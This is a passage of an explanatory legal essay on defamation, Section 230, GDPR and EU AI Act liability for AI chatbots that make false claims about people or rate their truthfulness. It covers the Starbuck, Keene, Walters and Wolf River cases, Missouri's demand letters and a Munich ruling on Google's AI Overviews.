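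Google told reporters that most of the claims concerned hallucinations by Bard, Gemini's predecessor, which it had addressed in 2023. That explanation fits poorly with the listed outputs, which are all from 2025. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* also quotes Google as saying that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading, which could matter if Starbuck's prompts invited the answers.

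James Keene's life inspired the television series *Black Bird*, in which a prisoner helps the FBI. He is suing Google, alleging that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case continue in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the amended complaint he filed on 14 October adds newer statements, including one that he was sentenced for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene says he was never charged with a weapons offence. A single false detail in an account of someone's criminal record is easier to miss than an invented murder.

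### Whether a disclaimer is enough

AI companies warn users that their products make mistakes, then cite those warnings in court to argue that nobody should have believed a false statement. The Georgia court gave this argument considerable weight, but Riehl, the user in that case, had also seen ChatGPT invent things before. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that the court also counted OpenAI's extensive warnings as evidence that it had not been negligent.

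In Keene's case, Google argued more broadly that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews conveyed facts. It made the argument in a brief of 12 January 2026, reported in Mealey's *Google* (2026). Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Adams also refused to rely on Google's warnings, since she couldn't tell which ones the relevant users had seen.

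Goldman points out that lawsuits of this kind would end if Google's argument succeeded everywhere. But the argument would also let a newspaper accuse people of crimes as long as it printed "some of this may be wrong" on its front page, which the law doesn't allow. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in a post listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. For example, a voter who thinks there is a 60% chance that Harrow committed perjury will still think less of her.

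A rating service would find it especially awkward to argue in its defence that no sensible person would rely on its scores, because its purpose is to tell people whom to believe. The argument would also contradict any advertising that called the scores reliable.

### What the company knew

Proving fault is likely to be the hardest part of a defamation claim for a public figure, who must show that a person knew or suspected the statement was false. A newspaper story has a reporter and an editor, but a chatbot can write an answer that no employee ever reads. Adams explains that Starbuck must eventually show actual malice in the individuals at Google responsible for the publication.

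In Georgia, at least, a developer is not negligent merely because it released a model knowing that it sometimes invents things. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent for releasing ChatGPT with that knowledge, and the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, no matter how careful it had been. Walters also did not dispute the statement by OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts against hallucination led the industry.

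A complaint can make the company aware of false outputs. In December 2023, Starbuck posted about false statements by Bard and tagged Google, and an employee contacted him that day. He wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025, and all 22 outputs came after those letters. Google objected that he hadn't disclosed the letters' contents or shown that they reached the people in charge of its AI. Adams thought both questions could wait until the two sides had exchanged evidence.

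The contents of such letters may decide a case. Suppose Harrow's lawyers tell a company that its chatbot falsely says she was convicted of perjury. If the chatbot repeats the claim a month later, staff who read the letter and did nothing will have trouble claiming ignorance. If it instead says that she faked her military service, nobody at the company knew about that falsehood, though the letter about the earlier one had warned them that answers about her needed attention. No ruling in these four cases settles whether such a warning amounts to reckless disregard.

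Keene's amended complaint relies on the same idea. He says he complained twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error", and that false statements continued into September 2026. If he can prove that the later statements repeated the ones he had complained about, his case will be much stronger than Walters's.

A fixed page about each politician is easier for a developer to correct, since staff can change one sentence and every reader will see the new version. It also creates a clear record of who read a complaint and left the page unchanged. Answers generated separately for each user are harder to correct, and each one may contain a new fabrication. OpenAI seems to have blocked some people's names in ChatGPT for this reason.

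Wolf River Electric may not have to prove actual malice in its libel case against Google. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost contracts, one of them worth $150,000. Google's AI allegedly told searchers that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company, and cited pages that did not support the claim. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that former customers gave the supposed lawsuit as their reason for cancelling. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million.

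The January ruling decided only which court would hear the case, after Google missed a 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. But the facts suggest how a private person might prove negligence where Walters failed. If the linked pages never mentioned a lawsuit, a second model that compared the summary with its sources could probably have caught the error, and a jury might think a careful company would have used one. A service that describes people's records could run the same check at little expense.

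### Section 230

Internet companies usually defend against defamation claims by citing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating them as the publisher of information somebody else provided. If a user posts on Facebook that Harrow is a perjurer, she can sue the user but generally not Meta. The immunity doesn't cover content the company created, even in part.

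Section 230 doesn't seem to protect a company from liability for its chatbot's answers, because the user supplies a question and the company's model writes the accusation. In the podcast *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer discuss why the law offers no protection for AI-generated content. Google's motion to dismiss Starbuck's claims argued only about publication, actual malice and damages, and didn't raise Section 230. This omission doesn't settle whether the law applies, but a company sure of its immunity would normally have argued it first.

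In Bouck, a case about advertising on social media, a court let claims go ahead on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. The American law firm Katten cautions in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that the ruling isn't binding and that appeal courts may disagree.

The form of an answer could also matter. A company whose chatbot displays PolitiFact's own words about Harrow can at least argue that somebody else provided the information. That argument is much weaker if the chatbot summarises 40 fact-checks in new sentences. It is weaker still for a score, because the number exists only in the company's own product.

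### Missouri's demands over a ranking of presidents

Companies also have to worry about officials who dislike an answer. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to a request to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Trump last. In the announcement, Bailey's office also accuses Microsoft's Copilot of giving a misleading answer, but doesn't list it among the chatbots that ranked Trump last.

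Bailey relied on Missouri's consumer-protection law. He argued that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral and might be deceiving customers if they had trained the chatbots to favour one side. In his letters, he asked for internal records on how the companies select or suppress inputs, and raised the possibility that they could lose the federal safe harbour for platforms that host other people's content.

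He called the request a "straightforward historical question" and cited the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem as evidence that the answers were wrong. But ranking presidents requires deciding how much weight to give an embassy move relative to a president's remarks or the number of attacks on Jews during his term. As with Avvo's ratings of lawyers, there is no correct order that a court could compare with the chatbots' lists.

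In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, two First Amendment scholars said the companies had a strong legal position, citing NRA v. Vullo (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the National Rifle Association, which claimed that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its politics. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said Bailey likewise couldn't threaten an investigation to change how private companies' products rank the president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford warned that such demands can work without a court's help, since companies may prefer to appease the official and any embarrassing emails they hand over can become public.

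Missouri does not appear to have sued or published any findings afterward, and Bailey has since left the post. According to Platformer, none of the companies publicly defended its answers at the time, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined or ignored Platformer's requests for comment.

The consumer-protection theory is sometimes stronger. If a company promised that its truthfulness ratings took no account of party, and internal messages showed staff lowering one party's scores, customers would have a real complaint about false advertising. The company could not defend its promise as opinion, because the promise would be a false statement about its own method.

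### Serious harm and honest opinion in England

English law is less favourable to publishers because it has no actual malice rule and a defendant who relies on truth has to prove it. But under the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant must first show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation.

An analysis on Inforrm, a media law blog, considers how Walters would have fared there. A statement seen by one person who didn't believe it would probably fail the serious-harm test. Chatbot answers also vary between users, so it may be difficult to show how many people saw the accusation, and courts have yet to settle who counts as the publisher of AI-generated text. The analysis adds that a court may find it harder to treat AI output as obviously unreliable once people routinely depend on it at work. Publishing a table of scores would avoid the uncertainty about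 audience and leave the company more exposed.

The 2013 Act also has a defence of honest opinion with three conditions. The words must be a statement of opinion, they must indicate the basis of that opinion at least in general terms, and an honest person must have been able to hold it on facts that existed at the time. "Harrow is careless with budget figures: 11 of the 16 that fact-checkers examined were false" should meet all three. A score of "34 out of 100" with no explanation might fail the second, because readers can't tell what it is based on.

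The defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. This test is awkward to apply to a chatbot's answer, because the model isn't the defendant and perhaps nobody at the company has formed a view of Harrow. A court might instead consider the company's general confidence in its method, but the company has little reason to count on that.

An English judgment may also be hard to collect in the United States, because the SPEECH Act of 2010 generally stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that don't meet First Amendment standards. The Act gives little protection to a company with offices and revenue in London, because English courts can still enforce the judgment there.

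### A German ruling on AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false and defamatory claims in AI Overview. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation of the court's order. The order is a temporary injunction, and Google has said it will appeal.

The court distinguished an AI Overview from ordinary search results. According to a scholar's summary in PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court relied partly on the fact that Google presents the material as its own structured summary. The judges added that people can use the internet well without AI Overviews but not without search engines.

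According to the trade magazine Security Management, the ruling also denied free-speech protection to statements in an AI Overview because they come from an algorithm rather than a person. If higher courts agree, a company that publishes scores might lose the defence that worked for Avvo. The reasoning is questionable for ratings, though, because people choose the formula and its weights, and a company could fairly say that the result expresses their judgement.

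### Personal data and profiling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, whether or not it is defamatory. Companies must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The EU's highest court has held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, so a rating of someone's truthfulness is very likely personal data too.

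The GDPR's accuracy rule applies most clearly to invented facts. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT had falsely said murdered two of his children. The answer also included correct details about his family and home town. Under the GDPR, he can demand correction without proving serious harm or lost income. It is less clear whether a truthfulness score can be inaccurate in the same sense, because a company can correct a miscount of someone's false statements but has no true score to restore.

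The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, and lists reliability as one of them. A truthfulness rating closely fits that definition. Profiling is allowed but requires a legal basis, and people can often object to it. They also generally have a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

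Leaving decisions to others may not protect a company that publishes truthfulness scores. The EU's highest court rejected a similar defense in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, if schools routinely rejected applicants with low truthfulness scores, the company could be responsible along with the schools. Voters who read a senator's score are in a different position, since each makes up their own mind and software doesn't decide the election.

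EU countries must also reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and they provide exemptions for journalism. The EU's highest court interprets journalism broadly, so a public, sourced table of politicians' statements has a reasonable claim to an exemption. The claim is much weaker for an AI system's private answer to a user about a builder or a former spouse.

### Social scoring

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring by governments and private companies. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover,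 whichever is higher.

A truthfulness score could meet the first part of this definition, since making public statements is a kind of social behaviour and a track record covers years. The part about consequences is harder to meet. When voters use a senator's past public statements to decide whether to believe her next one, the data and the use belong to the same context, and trusting her less isn't obviously disproportionate, so the ban probably doesn't apply.

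The ban could also apply if other organisations used the same technology. For example, a letting agency might buy a system that rates applicants' truthfulness from their social media posts, and turn away anyone who scores below 50. The posts may have been jokes or arguments about football, which have nothing to do with paying rent. A bank that refused Harrow a mortgage because of her budget speeches would face similar legal trouble. Replacing the number with a label such as "unreliable" might not help, because the ban covers classifying people as well as evaluating them.
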